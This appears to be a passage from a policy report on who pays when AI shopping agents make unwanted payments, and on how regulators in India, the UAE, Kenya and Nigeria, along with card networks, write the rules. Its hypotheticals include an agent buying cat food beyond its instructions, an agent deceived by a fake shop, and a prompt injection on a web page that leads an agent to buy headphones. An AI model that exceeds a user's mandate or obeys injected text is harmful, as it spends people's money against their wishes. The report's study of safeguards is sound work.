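In practice, the customer has to ask Safaricom quickly for a reversal on grounds of fraud or obvious error, because a fraudster can withdraw the money within minutes. The cat food purchase is neither fraud nor an obvious payment error, so the household depends on the supermarket's returns policy.

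A customer who disagrees with Safaricom can complain to the Central Bank of Kenya, and the Competition Authority deals with misleading sellers. But the central bank has called the lack of a clear redress system a critical gap, according to Kinyanjui in *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules*.

As part of a national financial inclusion strategy, the central bank promised to produce guidelines by the end of 2026 on compensating victims of digital fraud. It planned to write them with the Competition Authority and other financial regulators. Kinyanjui also cites a 2021 inquiry in which 82 per cent of respondents had received suspicious calls or messages from strangers.

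The planned structured compensation system would cover people who fall for scams. It could help the household in the fake shop case if the guidelines allow someone who typed their PIN in good faith to count as a victim. It would not help in the cat food case, because there was no scam.

### Permitted, but not wanted

The cat food purchase exposes a gap in all four countries' rules. The household gave the agent permission to spend, the bank received a genuine request, and the shop delivered what was ordered. None of them broke a payment rule, so the household bears the loss by default. The UAE's provision on customers' intentions might change that, but only if the central bank applies it to the choice of goods as well as to hidden charges.

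If the household had hired a person to buy the rice, that person would owe it the price of the cat food. Under section 211 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872, an agent who departs from the principal's directions must compensate the principal for any resulting loss. But the Act defines an agent as a person, and software cannot be sued. The household could argue that the AI company was its agent, since a company is a legal person. The company would probably reply that it only supplied a tool, and its terms of service may include that claim.

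Fresh approval does not close the gap by itself. The payee and amount on Kenya's PIN prompt were correct for the cat food. A screen listing "12 tins of cat food" would have been far more useful, though it would not reveal that a convincing shop was fake.

Even if the law covered intentions, evidence would be a problem because the household's instruction is in its chat with the AI company. In India, a bank might fail to prove customer negligence because it cannot see the chat. Or the chat might support the bank's case, since supermarkets sell cat food and buying it arguably satisfies the instruction "get some groceries".

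If customers could get a refund for every unwanted purchase, they could eat their groceries and then say they had wanted something else. Shops already deal with this by refunding goods that customers return, which works for sealed tins but not for fresh fish.

### What the industry proposed in October

Payment executives discussed liability at a Mumbai conference in October 2026. Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026) reports that Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, said "It can't be the agent" and that responsibility has to lie with the human or with the regulated company for which the agent acts.

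Kamdar based liability on the customer's mandate. Customers could bear the loss if they did not specify proper safeguards or their intent. If they gave clear consent and the agent exceeded the mandate, the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay. He compared a good liability framework to a car's brakes, which give the driver the confidence to go fast.

Rishi Chhabra, Visa's country manager for India, said the existing rules were made for a human world and the industry would need to establish who is responsible. Pramod Mulani, a vice-president at Juspay, an Indian company that supplies payment software to merchants, was also on the panel. Business Standard reports that executives from all three companies wanted clear liability rules, robust authentication and traceability.

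All three companies would earn more if AI agents made more payments. Amazon can be the shop, the payment app and the supplier of the agent in the same purchase, so it has a particular interest in a rule that makes customers bear the loss when their instructions are vague. Visa already writes dispute rules for its own network and would benefit if regulators left this question to the industry. Juspay sells the kind of payment technology that new authentication and tracing rules would require.

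Under Kamdar's rule, who pays for the cat food depends on how the customer worded the instruction. A household that typed "groceries under 3,800 rupees" could be said to have failed to specify its intent, and would have to pay. A household that typed "only rice, lentils, vegetables and oil" would get its money back. Few people write shopping instructions that carefully. The company designs the screen where they write them, and could ask "Do you have any pets?" before the first order. A fairer version of the rule would hold the company responsible for an ambiguity it could have cleared up with one question.

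Kamdar's rule does not clearly settle who bears the loss on the oil. The household gave clear instructions and the agent followed them, buying oil within the set limit, so neither half of the rule applies. This is a serious omission, because criminals could use fake shops to deceive AI agents across thousands of households.

It is unclear which regulated company would pay. In the pilots on ChatGPT and Claude, the regulated parties include Razorpay and banks, while OpenAI and Anthropic supply the models that interpret the request. Razorpay could end up refunding customers for mistakes made by software it did not write. It could recover the money from the AI company if their contract allowed it, but a small payment firm would have little power to insist on such a term.

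For purchases this small, investigating may cost more than refunding. One workable rule would make the regulated company refund a disputed agent purchase first, up to the customer's own weekly limit, and then recover the money from the AI company or the seller. The customer would return whatever could be returned. A yearly cap on claims would deter abuse and be less harsh than India's limit of one claim in a lifetime. The household would get back its 1,900 rupees for the oil within days, and 1,400 for the cat food once it had sent the tins back.

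## Do the central banks' own AI rules cover payment agents?

Making a regulated company pay for an AI agent's mistakes would be easier if central banks already told such companies how to deal with agents. Since 2025, officials at all four central banks have written or spoken about AI, but mostly about the AI that banks use themselves, and very little of what they have produced is binding.

### The bank's AI and the customer's AI

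A bank in Mumbai might use AI to score loan applications and look for fraud. The bank chooses the software, can test it, and can switch it off. Rules on this kind of AI govern how the bank picks, checks and supervises its own systems.

A customer might use an AI company's assistant that sends payment orders to their bank. The bank did not choose that software and may not know it exists. A useful rule would cover how the agent identifies itself, what proves the customer's permission and when the bank may refuse the order.

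An agent that a bank puts in its own app acts for the customer, but the bank supplies it, so rules on the bank's own AI apply.

### India: a committee and a draft on models

In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India appointed a committee on AI in finance, led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its report, FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence), published in August 2025, made 26 recommendations. One says that financial firms should remain liable for losses their AI causes customers, but that supervisors should be lenient about a first mistake if the firm had taken proper precautions. The recommendations are not binding, and this one does not settle who pays for losses caused by a customer's own AI.

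In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published a draft on model risk, the danger that a firm relies on a faulty or misused model. Indian Cooperative's *RBI Proposes AI and Model Risk Management Norms for Co-op Banks* (2026) traces the draft to FREE-AI and to an August 2024 draft about models used in lending.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* defines a model as a system that processes data with statistical, economic or other techniques, including AI, to produce results that a firm uses in its operations or decisions. Even a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set loan rates. The firm is accountable for every model it uses, including those it buys.

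Suppose a bank wants to add an agent to its app that pays bills and orders groceries, using an AI company's model. Under the draft, the bank should:

- list the model in an inventory, with a named owner and an independent validator
- give it a risk tier that reflects how much autonomy it has
- validate the model itself, even if the supplier has already certified it, and secure the right to audit it
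- get approval from the board's risk committee if the model is in the top tier
- protect it against prompt injection, meaning text written to mislead the model
- tell customers they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a person
- keep a way to override the model or shut it down.

These are sensible conditions for software that spends other people's money. Validation would be the hardest to meet, because a small co-operative bank can do little to test a large AI company's model, and the supplier may change the model after the test. The draft suggests that a bank limit its use of a model if the supplier discloses too little.

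### Does the draft reach a customer's own agent?

The Reserve Bank's draft never mentions AI agents. But it holds firms accountable for outside models they rely on, and a literal reading of that rule could include agents. In the ChatGPT pilot on UPI, for example, a bank may debit an account because OpenAI's model prepared the order. On that reading, every bank whose customers used ChatGPT would have to validate OpenAI's model for itself, which the Reserve Bank is unlikely to have meant.

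The draft also misses some of the most important firms. It applies to 11 types of firm, including banks, lenders and credit bureaus. It does not cover NPCI, which would run the postponed Unified Agent Protocol, or payment companies without a banking or lending licence, although such companies connect the AI models to UPI in the pilots.

The omission probably reflects the draft's origins in rules on lending. The final version would replace a chapter on credit risk models in guidance from 2002. Bank staff can check the score or price that a lending model produces, but a payment agent takes an action, often outside the bank, and the money has gone by the time anyone checks it.

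Almost every requirement in the draft uses the word "should", and the Reserve Bank's binding Directions prevail where they conflict with the draft. Comments closed on 24 July 2026, according to the Reserve Bank of India (2026), and the draft has no force until the Reserve Bank issues a final version. The Reserve Bank may also add requirements for AI models later.

### Swaminathan on consent and accountability

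Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. focused increasingly on the customer's side of the question during 2026. In January he urged banks to make sure customers understand what they are authorising on a screen, as Panda (2026) reports. In April he discussed consent, access and purpose limits for AI systems that use customers' data, according to Business Today's *RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan calls for adequate safeguards* (2026). The speech the Reserve Bank put online on 7 December dealt with software that takes actions.

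According to Prokerala, he argued that consent, authentication and accountability all change when technology moves from advising customers to acting for them, so banks must think beyond conventional model governance. That amounts to a criticism of the June draft, which is mostly conventional model governance with an extra chapter on AI. He also wanted supervisors to consider both how firms govern each agent and how agents might affect the wider financial system.

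On accountability, Swaminathan said institutions could delegate tasks to technology but "cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences". This is clear enough for a bank's own agent, but much less clear for an agent the customer chose. In that case the customer, not the bank, delegated the task, and the AI company that carries it out may not be an institution the Reserve Bank regulates. The speech creates no duties, but it gives banks a good idea of what the Reserve Bank may ask them about.

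### The UAE: guidance for licensed firms

The UAE's central bank has gone further than the other three by completing a Guidance Note on AI and machine learning. It published the Note on 11 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*. The bank announced on 23 February, in *CBUAE Issues Guidance Note to Protect Consumers* (2026), that the Note applies to all licensed financial institutions. Its older *Guidelines for Financial Institutions adopting Enabling Technologies*, issued jointly with other UAE regulators, has a chapter on AI and is also for firms that adopt the technology themselves.

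The Note is not legally binding, but banks should expect supervisors to raise it in their assessments, according to the law firm Hadef & Partners (2026). It makes boards and senior managers responsible for what their AI does. Under the Note, firms should test for bias at least once a year and tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

How much human oversight a system needs depends on the risk. The Note distinguishes systems that need a person's approval, systems that a person monitors, and systems that run alone, which firms are expected to keep to lower-risk processes. "High-impact decisions" need meaningful human oversight. Hadef & Partners define these as decisions that materially affect a customer's access to financial products or services, such as loan approvals, prices or the outcomes of insurance claims.

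That definition works poorly for payments. Buying rice does not affect anyone's access to a financial product, so a bank could reasonably classify an agent that spends 75 dirhams (about $20) at a time as low-risk and let it run unsupervised. The same agent could make a hundred wrong purchases in a night, none of which would count as a high-impact decision. A better measure of a payment agent's risk would be how much money it could lose before somebody noticed.

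The Note could still cover more payment agents than India's draft, because a company with an open finance licence seems to count as a licensed institution under the Note. If an AI company got such a licence, its shopping agent would be a licensed firm's own AI. If the company instead worked through a licensed partner, the partner would remain accountable for the agent and should keep the power to suspend it. The Note would not cover an agent that logs in to the bank's website with the customer's password.

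### Kenya: a survey and a promised note

In March 2025 the Central Bank of Kenya sent a questionnaire about AI to 125 institutions: 37 commercial banks, a mortgage company, 14 microfinance banks, three credit bureaus and 70 digital lenders. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector*, published that July, reported that half the respondents had adopted AI by the end of 2024 (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025). The share was 66 per cent among commercial banks and 43 per cent among digital lenders, and none of the credit bureaus had adopted it.

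The most common use was assessing credit risk, at 65 per cent, followed by cybersecurity at 54 and customer service at 43. These percentages presumably refer to the institutions that had adopted AI, since only half had. Starting payments was not among the top five uses. The sample had no category for mobile money providers, so the survey shows little about AI at Safaricom.

Of the institutions surveyed, 93 per cent wanted the Central Bank of Kenya to issue guidance. Matu Mugo, its director of bank supervision, said at an event in November 2025 that a Guidance Note on AI was being prepared and would set out expectations, risks, safeguards and good practices, according to Business Today Kenya's *CBK Sets New Tone for Responsible AI as Financial Sector Embraces Automation* (2025). The institutions had asked for help with governance, risk management and reporting incidents, all of which concern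 a firm's own AI.

The central bank is still mainly concerned with lending, and has warned banks against using AI to approve or reject loans (Ngugi, *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans*). That priority is understandable, because Kenya's 256 licensed digital lenders have made 8.37 million loans worth over 150 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion). Kevin Mutiso writes on allAfrica that these lenders use models rather than credit officers to assess applications. Far fewer Kenyans have so far let an AI agent make payments for them.

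The central bank is also considering AI agents for its own work. Robert Mudida, its research director, said in November 2026 that there were opportunities in areas such as payments but "also great dangers, so we are going slowly", allAfrica reports. The bank would keep human oversight of decisions. Using its own agents could teach the bank how they fail, but would not create any rules for the agents Kenyans use.

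The *AI Guidance Note* (2026) from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) deals with privacy. It matters to an AI company that stores a customer's spending history, but M-Pesa would need a payment rule to decide whether to accept the company's requests.

### Nigeria: warnings about access

Nigeria's central bank has said more about AI agents than Kenya's, though in speeches. At a cybersecurity conference on 18 November 2026, Rakiya Yusuf, who heads its payments supervision, said institutions should never give AI "more access, authority, or autonomy" than they can safely manage. She also called for tighter identity and access controls, human oversight and safeguards for AI suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026), which relies on BusinessDay's account.

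Yusuf's principle suits payment agents well, because a household that lets software spend 55,000 naira a week is also deciding how much autonomy it can manage. But she was addressing the institutions that install the AI, and a bank can't apply her test to a customer's agent when it has no record of the agent or its authority.

In September, Yusuf warned that a weakness in one bank or technology supplier could spread quickly through connected institutions (Ujah 2026, *Nigeria*). An AI company whose agents pay from accounts at twenty banks would create that kind of connection, even if none of the banks had hired it as a supplier.

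Officials also worry about criminals using AI. Blaise Ijebor, the central bank's chief risk officer, called AI perhaps "the greatest productivity tool ever given to cybercriminals", according to ThisDay's *CBN, Stakeholders Harp on Collaboration to Drive Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). He was referring to imitated voices, convincing emails and synthetic identities. Losses to digital payment fraud nevertheless halved in 2025, to 25.85 billion naira (about $19 million), EconoTimes reports. The central bank credited better monitoring and linking Bank Verification Numbers to national identity numbers.

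Nigeria's most detailed work on automation concerns compliance. In May 2025 the central bank published draft standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems, which scan payments for signs of crime. The standards cover the software banks use to monitor customers but not the customers' own software, though these systems would also scan a payment agent's transactions.

National AI laws could apply to companies that no central bank licenses. Nigerian legislators have proposed several AI bills since 2023, and Kenya's government launched a national AI strategy in March 2025. But a general AI law has to suit hospitals, employers and shops, so it would probably give banks little guidance on which payment orders to accept.

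### Can a bank tell the customer from the agent?

Swaminathan's question about credentials is a good test of all these documents. Suppose a customer in Pune gives an AI agent her UPI PIN and control of her phone so that it can pay a 1,900-rupee electricity bill. The agent pays the bill, but a minute later a prompt injection on a web page causes it to spend 4,000 rupees on headphones. For both payments, the bank receives the correct PIN from the customer's phone.

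| Document | Does it bind banks? | What it offers the bank in Pune's position |
|---|---|---|
| India's draft on model risk | No | Advice on keeping its fraud-detection models accurate |
| Swaminathan's December speech | No | The question itself, and a call to record and enforce each agent's authority |
| The UAE's Guidance Note | No, but supervisors are likely to use it | Oversight of agents that licensed firms supply, but no way to spot others |
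| Kenya's survey | No | Nothing |
| Nigerian officials' speeches | No | A call for tighter identity and access controls, without a method |

India's draft comes closest to addressing payment agents, though indirectly. Under the draft, a bank's fraud-detection system counts as a model, and the bank should watch for changes in the data that make it less accurate. Systems trained on people's habits will face this problem as agents spread, because a legitimate agent's payments can look like fraud. The bank would have to retrain the system or wrongly flag payments from a growing number of honest customers.

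Better detection could show the bank that software had entered the PIN, but not whether the customer wanted the payment. The bank might notice that the PIN arrived faster than a person could type it. However, software also entered the PIN for the electricity bill, which she did want to pay. To tell the two payments apart, the bank would need her instruction to the agent, which it doesn't have.

It would be better for the agent to pay under its own marker, such as UPI Circle's program ID or the UAE's consent number, than to use the customer's credentials. Payment rules, not AI rules, created both markers. Neither would have shown that the customer didn't want headphones, but a permission limited to the electricity company would have blocked the purchase.

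There is a reasonable case for leaving payment agents to the payment rules. Validation and board approval make sense for software that a bank selects, but not for every assistant its customers use. On that view, the AI guidance rightly covers only the bank's own systems, and the real gap is that only some payment networks give agents an identity.

Customers also have to use the official route. UPI Circle's monthly cap is far below the 100,000 rupees a day that someone can usually send with their own PIN. A customer who finds the lower limit inconvenient can give the agent the PIN, and the bank will no longer be able to see the agent. Tight limits on approved agents therefore protect customers who accept them, but give others a reason to avoid the official route.

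## Who will write the rules for AI agents outside the US and EU?

In India, the operator of the payment network drafts the rules for AI agents, and the central bank decides whether they take effect. The UAE's central bank writes the rules and also owns the network. In Kenya, a phone company's contracts set many of the rules. Nigeria's central bank wrote rules for outside firms but has not yet opened the system those rules cover. The reasons for these differences give some idea of who will write the rules for AI agents in these four countries and elsewhere.

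### Why the four systems differ

Ownership of the network is the most obvious explanation. Banks own NPCI, a not-for-profit company. According to *Fast payments design and adoption*, a 2024 article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), private banks and the Reserve Bank of India make UPI's rules jointly through NPCI. The UAE's central bank owns the instant payment platform and the hub, so it could order banks to connect without bargaining with another owner. Safaricom owns M-Pesa, and developers need its permission.

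Nigeria is an exception. Its banks and central bank own the Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System, much as Indian banks own NPCI, but Nigeria has no equivalent of UPI Circle and its open banking launch keeps slipping. The BIS article suggests a reason: large banks may have little incentive to join a shared system, so the regulator may have to compel them. Brazil's central bank did this for its instant payment system, Pix. Nigeria's central bank gave committees of bankers a large role in open banking, even though banks could lose customers because of it.

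The article also uses monthly data from 13 countries to estimate how much ownership affects use. Public ownership was associated with 1.8 per cent more payments per person, and letting non-banks take part with 3.5 per cent more. Both effects are small, the sample covers few countries, and its largest network, UPI, is not publicly owned. The non-bank result matters more for AI agents, because their makers are not banks.

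Customers' phones explain less of the difference between these countries. The South African Reserve Bank's *Retail payments evolution* (2025) uses M-Pesa to illustrate how phone networks can replace traditional banking infrastructure. M-Pesa began on handsets that could do little more than call and send texts, and its PIN prompt still works on them. That is why customers in Kenya consent through a short prompt with no room for a shopping list, while a UAE bank's app can show the payee, the limits and the expiry date. But phones don't explain why India and Nigeria, which both have many smartphones and many basic phones, have systems with little in common, or why Safaricom allows larger standing payments without a new PIN than India does.

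Fraud explains when regulators act better than it explains which rules they choose. India's reported losses to digital payment fraud in 2025 came to about $1.60 per inhabitant. Nigeria's came to about 17 cents in 2024 and halved the following year. The two countries count fraud differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold gap. Yet Nigeria has the stricter rule on devices. It limits a banking app to one device, while India lets a customer link five devices or programs to an account through UPI Circle.

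The remaining explanation is the law. India's Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007 requires payment system operators to have the Reserve Bank's authorisation and follow its directions, which is why NPCI had to postpone the planned public launch of its Unified Agent Protocol. The UAE's 2025 law makes open finance a licensed activity. Kenya's law has no category for a firm that only sends payment orders, so Safaricom fills the gap. Nigeria is again the exception, because its central bank has broad powers and imposed the one-device rule within four months of announcing it. It had the authority to open the banks' systems.

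*Competition in retail digital payments* (Natalizi and Shreeti, 2026), a BIS paper, distinguishes between central banks that operate payment systems, oversee them, or act as catalysts by bringing the industry together. It says the choice depends on mandates and institutions. The UAE's central bank is an operator, and India's is mainly an overseer with a strong veto. Nigeria's has behaved like a catalyst in open banking, which works only if the industry shares its goals.

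Who writes the rules depends mostly on ownership and legal power. Whoever can refuse a connection to the network tends to write them, within any limits a higher authority enforces in practice.

### A national operator under a veto

NPCI's best claim to write the rules is its reach, because every bank on UPI would have to be able to read any marker for AI agents that NPCI added to the network's messages. Its view of the whole system also matters. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that correlated behaviour by AI agents could strain payment systems. For example, thousands of agents built on the same model might all decide to pay at 9 a.m. No single bank or AI company would notice this early, but NPCI can see the load across the network.

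A common protocol would also preserve customers' choice. *Growing Retail Digital Payments* (Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria, 2025), an IMF study of the complete record of UPI transactions, argues that interoperability encourages people to pay digitally because they can use whichever app they like. If the same applied to AI agents, a customer could switch from ChatGPT to Claude without changing banks.

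The main weakness of operator-written rules is that an operator can design a protocol but cannot decide who bears the losses, so it has to wait for the regulator. Private systems sometimes launch without waiting, as Pine Labs' P3P did three months before NPCI's planned launch. If the hold lasts through 2027, shops and banks may by then have adapted to several private systems, which NPCI would have to accommodate or replace.

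A national register of agents also gives attackers a single target. Davidovic and Tourpe note that a criminal could trigger a badly designed kill switch and stop legitimate payments. They prefer controls in several places, with graduated responses instead of a complete shutdown.

NPCI would also depend on companies with their own plans for AI agents. Google runs one of the two dominant UPI apps, makes the Gemini assistant and has written its own protocol for agent payments. It would gain if the definition of an approved agent suited Gemini.

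### A central bank with licences and a hub

The UAE's approach has the clearest chain of responsibility. A licensed company sends each payment order, the central bank can inspect that company, and a published table lists what the company owes when something goes wrong. Lawyers and payment specialists at a June 2026 meeting thought the UK's similar licence for payment initiation firms could be adapted to AI agents, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). A country that already licenses such firms would not have to create a new category of company.

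This approach is hard to copy because it needs a central bank willing to pay for shared infrastructure and compel banks to use it. A bank in Lagos also has many more customers to protect than most banks in Dubai. In Nigeria, the written framework has achieved little without that funding and compulsion.

Licensing also puts the cost on firms that already hold licences. Participants at the roundtable worried that if regulators have authority only over financial firms, those firms will carry the whole compliance burden while technology companies remain unregulated. A small UAE payment firm could have to pay for the mistakes of a model it did not build. The central bank could reduce that problem by applying its 2025 law directly to the AI company. But a customer whose agent pays by card bypasses the hub.

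### A dominant company's terms

Safaricom could write rules for AI agents faster than any government. Its contract already requires businesses to follow the manuals it issues, so it could make every agent identify itself and could disconnect any that did not. Because it handles nearly all of Kenya's retail payments, it could also spot one faulty agent making the same mistake in thousands of accounts.

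Safaricom could serve its own interests by giving its own agent better access than it gives competitors' agents. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable saw a similar pattern on Apple's phones, where only Siri, Apple's own assistant, works across the whole device and other assistants have to stay within particular apps. Customers in Kenya would notice only that one agent was more convenient.

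Shops may also decide which agents can buy from them, and some participants expected merchants to have more say in this than customers. A supermarket chain in Nairobi, rather than the Central Bank of Kenya or Safaricom, might decide to admit an agent that sends it customers and block one that compares its prices with a competitor's.

Kenya's draft payments bill would open up data more than payments, so under current plans Safaricom's terms would still be the rules that matter most to an AI company.

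### Card networks and technology firms

Visa, Mastercard and Google have each published a method for AI agents to prove who they are or what a customer has allowed them to do. The three methods address different problems.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps shops tell an approved shopping agent from other programs that visit their websites. The agent signs its request with a secret key. The shop looks up the matching public key in a directory and checks the signature, which covers the time and the shop's address, so a criminal who copied the request could not reuse it at another shop. The request also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can carry details that help the shop recognise the customer.

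Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and pass verification before they make any transaction on the network, as The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic payment transactions across Latin America* reports. An approved agent gets a card token that Mastercard can link to that agent and to the cardholder's permission, so the bank that issued the card can see that software made the purchase. Mastercard is adding Verifiable Intent, a system that keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the cardholder authorised.

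Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, focuses on the customer's instructions to the agent. If the customer is present, they sign the final basket and price. If they are away, they sign a mandate in advance that sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price or a deadline. The signature is cryptographic, so any later change to the text can be detected. AP2 is open to any company and does not depend on a particular payment network. Google's published plans include eventual support for UPI and Pix.

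If an agent bought cat food that a household hadn't asked for, Visa's protocol would show only that an approved agent placed the order, which nobody disputes. AP2 or Verifiable Intent might show that the household had asked for rice, lentils and oil. Banks in all four countries lack this evidence, and it is the best argument for letting these companies write the technical standards. The record would be less useful if the household had signed a vague mandate for "groceries", or had signed a mandate written by the agent without reading it.

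Mastercard has moved furthest in the four countries. Its UAE pilot with Majid Al Futtaim included Agent Pay's first transaction outside the US, and the UAE's minister for AI attended the launch, according to Zawya's *Mastercard brings agentic payments to life with Majid Al Futtaim*. Mastercard also made live agent payments in India in 2026. The first used cards from Axis Bank and RBL Bank, according to Infinity Compliance's *Mastercard’s Nitendra Rajput*. Neither Kenya nor Nigeria is among the countries The Paypers lists. Visa has started preparing three large UAE banks for agent payments.

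Indian firms also help spread the card networks' systems. Business Today's *When AI shops for you* (2026) reports that Mastercard chose CCAvenue, an Indian payments platform, to bring its Click to Pay service to online shops in the UAE. Click to Pay stores shoppers' card details so they don't have to type them at each shop, which is also useful to software that shops on their behalf.

NPCI, which runs India's domestic card network, RuPay, has been working on a RuPay Agentic Protocol alongside the one for UPI, according to Business Standard. Its details are not public. RuPay credit cards can already be linked to UPI, so a customer might one day use a single permission for both. The Reserve Bank would presumably raise the same questions about liability that held up the UPI protocol.

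The card networks' main weakness is their small share of much of this market. Most payments in India run over UPI, and Kenyans mostly use M-Pesa. Fees could also be an obstacle. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, charged a 4 per cent fee in early 2026, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. That would add up to 36 rupees on a 900-rupee grocery order, whereas India abolished merchant fees on ordinary UPI payments in 2020.

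The technology companies' standards are also unsettled. By June, OpenAI had withdrawn the Instant Checkout pilot, according to the Clifford Chance notes, which list four competing standards that appeared within a year. One of them, x402, lets programs pay each other over the web. It had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions before its volumes fell, and participants wondered whether incentives had inflated the early figures.

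A card network cannot overrule a determined central bank. In July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred Mastercard from signing up new cardholders in India because it had not complied with a rule on storing payment data there. The ban lasted 11 months. Visa and Mastercard can write the format an agent uses to prove its identity, but they can use it only if the regulator tolerates it.

### Parliaments

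Central banks license financial firms, so a legislature may be the only body able to impose duties on an AI company that never handles the money. A legislature could also define in law what it means to give software authority to spend. The Clifford Chance notes record the view that no legally recognised framework yet exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person.

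One participant suggested requiring agents to act in the customer's best interests. In practice, the law would have to place this duty on the company behind the agent. It would cover a shop's AI assistant that steers customers towards the most expensive cooking oil, a practice that breaks no payment rule if the customer has agreed to the price. Participants had little faith in disclosure as an alternative, because people rarely read or understand it.

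Legislatures are slow, though, as Kenya's was with M-Pesa, and a general AI law would probably cover payment orders only briefly. In November 2025 India's IT ministry concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now.

A national law is also hard to enforce against a company with no local office. A Kenyan court could order a foreign AI company to compensate a household, but the money would be hard to collect. Safaricom, however, can disconnect the company's software.

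### Selling UPI abroad

India's rules could spread with its technology. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* for 2025-26 describes continued work to expand the global reach of UPI and RuPay. Some of this work lets Indian travellers pay foreign shops from their UPI apps. NPCI's international subsidiary also helps other countries build their own networks, and has signed agreements with the central banks of Namibia and Peru. Kenya's planned instant payment system draws on UPI.

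India exports UPI in two ways, and different rules apply to each. An Indian tourist who uses UPI to pay a shop in Dubai is still an Indian bank's customer, so Indian authentication rules apply. A country that builds its own UPI-style network gets the message formats and software features, but not India's limits on amounts or its refund rules. If NPCI added a register of AI agents to the package, a small central bank might adopt most of the register's default settings, because it may not have the specialists to draft alternatives. NPCI could then influence how AI agents pay in countries where the Reserve Bank has no authority.

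The UAE's domestic card scheme, Jaywan, uses technology that NPCI developed for RuPay. NPCI provides it under a 2023 agreement with Al Etihad Payments, a subsidiary of the UAE's central bank. The UAE would therefore be an obvious second market for a RuPay protocol for AI agents. Al Etihad Payments could adopt the protocol's technical part and keep the UAE's own rules on consent and refunds.

Software agents may gain access to links between national payment networks more slowly than people do. UPI has been linked to Singapore's PayNow since 2023. Project Nexus, started by the BIS Innovation Hub, links the domestic systems of several Asian countries through one gateway, according to Payment Expert (2026). But software connected through UPI Circle is allowed to pay only within India, so it cannot use these links. For that to change, India would have to accept another country's register of agents,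 or that country would have to accept India's.

Several people at the Clifford Chance roundtable were sceptical about cross-border solutions and expected "walled gardens" along national lines. Some evidence from Africa supports their view. Payment Expert reports that a new continental card has encouraged central banks to favour local payment networks, lower merchants' fees and keep transaction data in their own countries. A central bank with those aims would have reason to be wary of both NPCI's register and Visa's.

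### Connecting different rules

Project Aperta, led by the BIS, tried a way for countries to cooperate without adopting the same rules. The central banks of the UAE and Brazil, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority took part. CBUAE (2026) announced the project's completion on 17 June 2026.

Open finance networks use different data formats and different ways of checking that a firm is genuine. Project Aperta put a neutral layer between networks to translate their messages and credentials, while each country kept its own framework. The project tested two uses across five economies. In one, a business shared verified information with a financial firm abroad to open an account with fewer manual checks. The other followed a trade finance deal from contract to settlement using structured data.

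Neither test involved an AI agent buying anything, but the same design could let a bank in São Paulo confirm that the company behind an agent holds a UAE licence. The project included the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, whose codes identify companies across borders and could help a bank trace an agent to the company responsible for it.

Aperta would not settle which country's refund rules apply if that agent bought from a fake shop. The UAE makes the licensed third party liable in many cases, while another country might make the customer bear the loss. A translation layer can show each side what the other has checked, but the two regulators would still have to agree on who pays.

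The project released its designs and reference code for anyone to use, so Nigeria could borrow parts of them for its own open banking system. That system's delays, however, have had more to do with governance than with software.

### Brazil and Singapore

If the body that can refuse connections to a payment network usually writes its rules, Brazil's central bank will probably write the rules for AI agents that pay by Pix. It owns and runs Pix, supervises the banks and requires the large ones to take part. By July 2024 Pix accounted for 43 per cent of Brazil's cashless transactions, more than credit and debit cards, according to a 2025 speech from the BIS.

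Brazil's central bank suspended payments through WhatsApp in June 2020, about a week after their launch, although Visa and Mastercard were supporting the service. It approved them the following year. This is the closest precedent for India's postponed protocol, and it suggests that a central bank may later allow a new payment method it has put on hold.

Brazil has since built a standing permission that an agent could use. Pix Automático, which began in June 2025, lets a customer approve recurring payments once and set a maximum for each. The central bank wrote its rules, and banks had to offer it to payers. Like India's AutoPay, it suits payments to a known payee better than purchases by an agent that shops around.

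Agent payments by card are also spreading. The Paypers reports that Mastercard said in 2026 that nearly every bank issuing its cards in Latin America could already handle its agent tokens. So the prediction holds for Pix but not for all of Brazil's payments, and an AI company that disliked the central bank's terms could start with cards.

In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including the government's support for its own electronic payment services. A central bank could face a similar complaint if it requires every AI agent to use a national register and so keeps out agents that Visa or Mastercard has approved.

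Singapore fits the pattern less well. Banks have long run the country's instant payment schemes under the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, and in 2025 the authority and the largest banks announced that a single company would manage them. If Singapore followed the Indian model, that company would draft a protocol for AI agents and the authority would approve it.

Singapore's best-known rules for agents came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media. Its 2026 framework gives guidance to any organisation that deploys AI agents. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, the main measures are to assess the risks before choosing a task for an agent, limit the agent's access to tools and data, set points at which a person has to approve, and teach users their responsibilities. In late 2025 the central bank consulted on guidelines for financial firms'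 own use of AI, including agents. Those guidelines are closer to India's draft on model risk than the 2026 framework is.

Mastercard has completed live agent payments in Singapore. The country therefore has a technology regulator advising on how agents behave, a financial regulator advising banks, and a card network deciding which agents can use its cards. This arrangement is quick because none of the three has had to wait for the others, but a household whose agent bought the wrong thing could not rely on any one of them to resolve the problem.

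### Spending is only part of what an agent does

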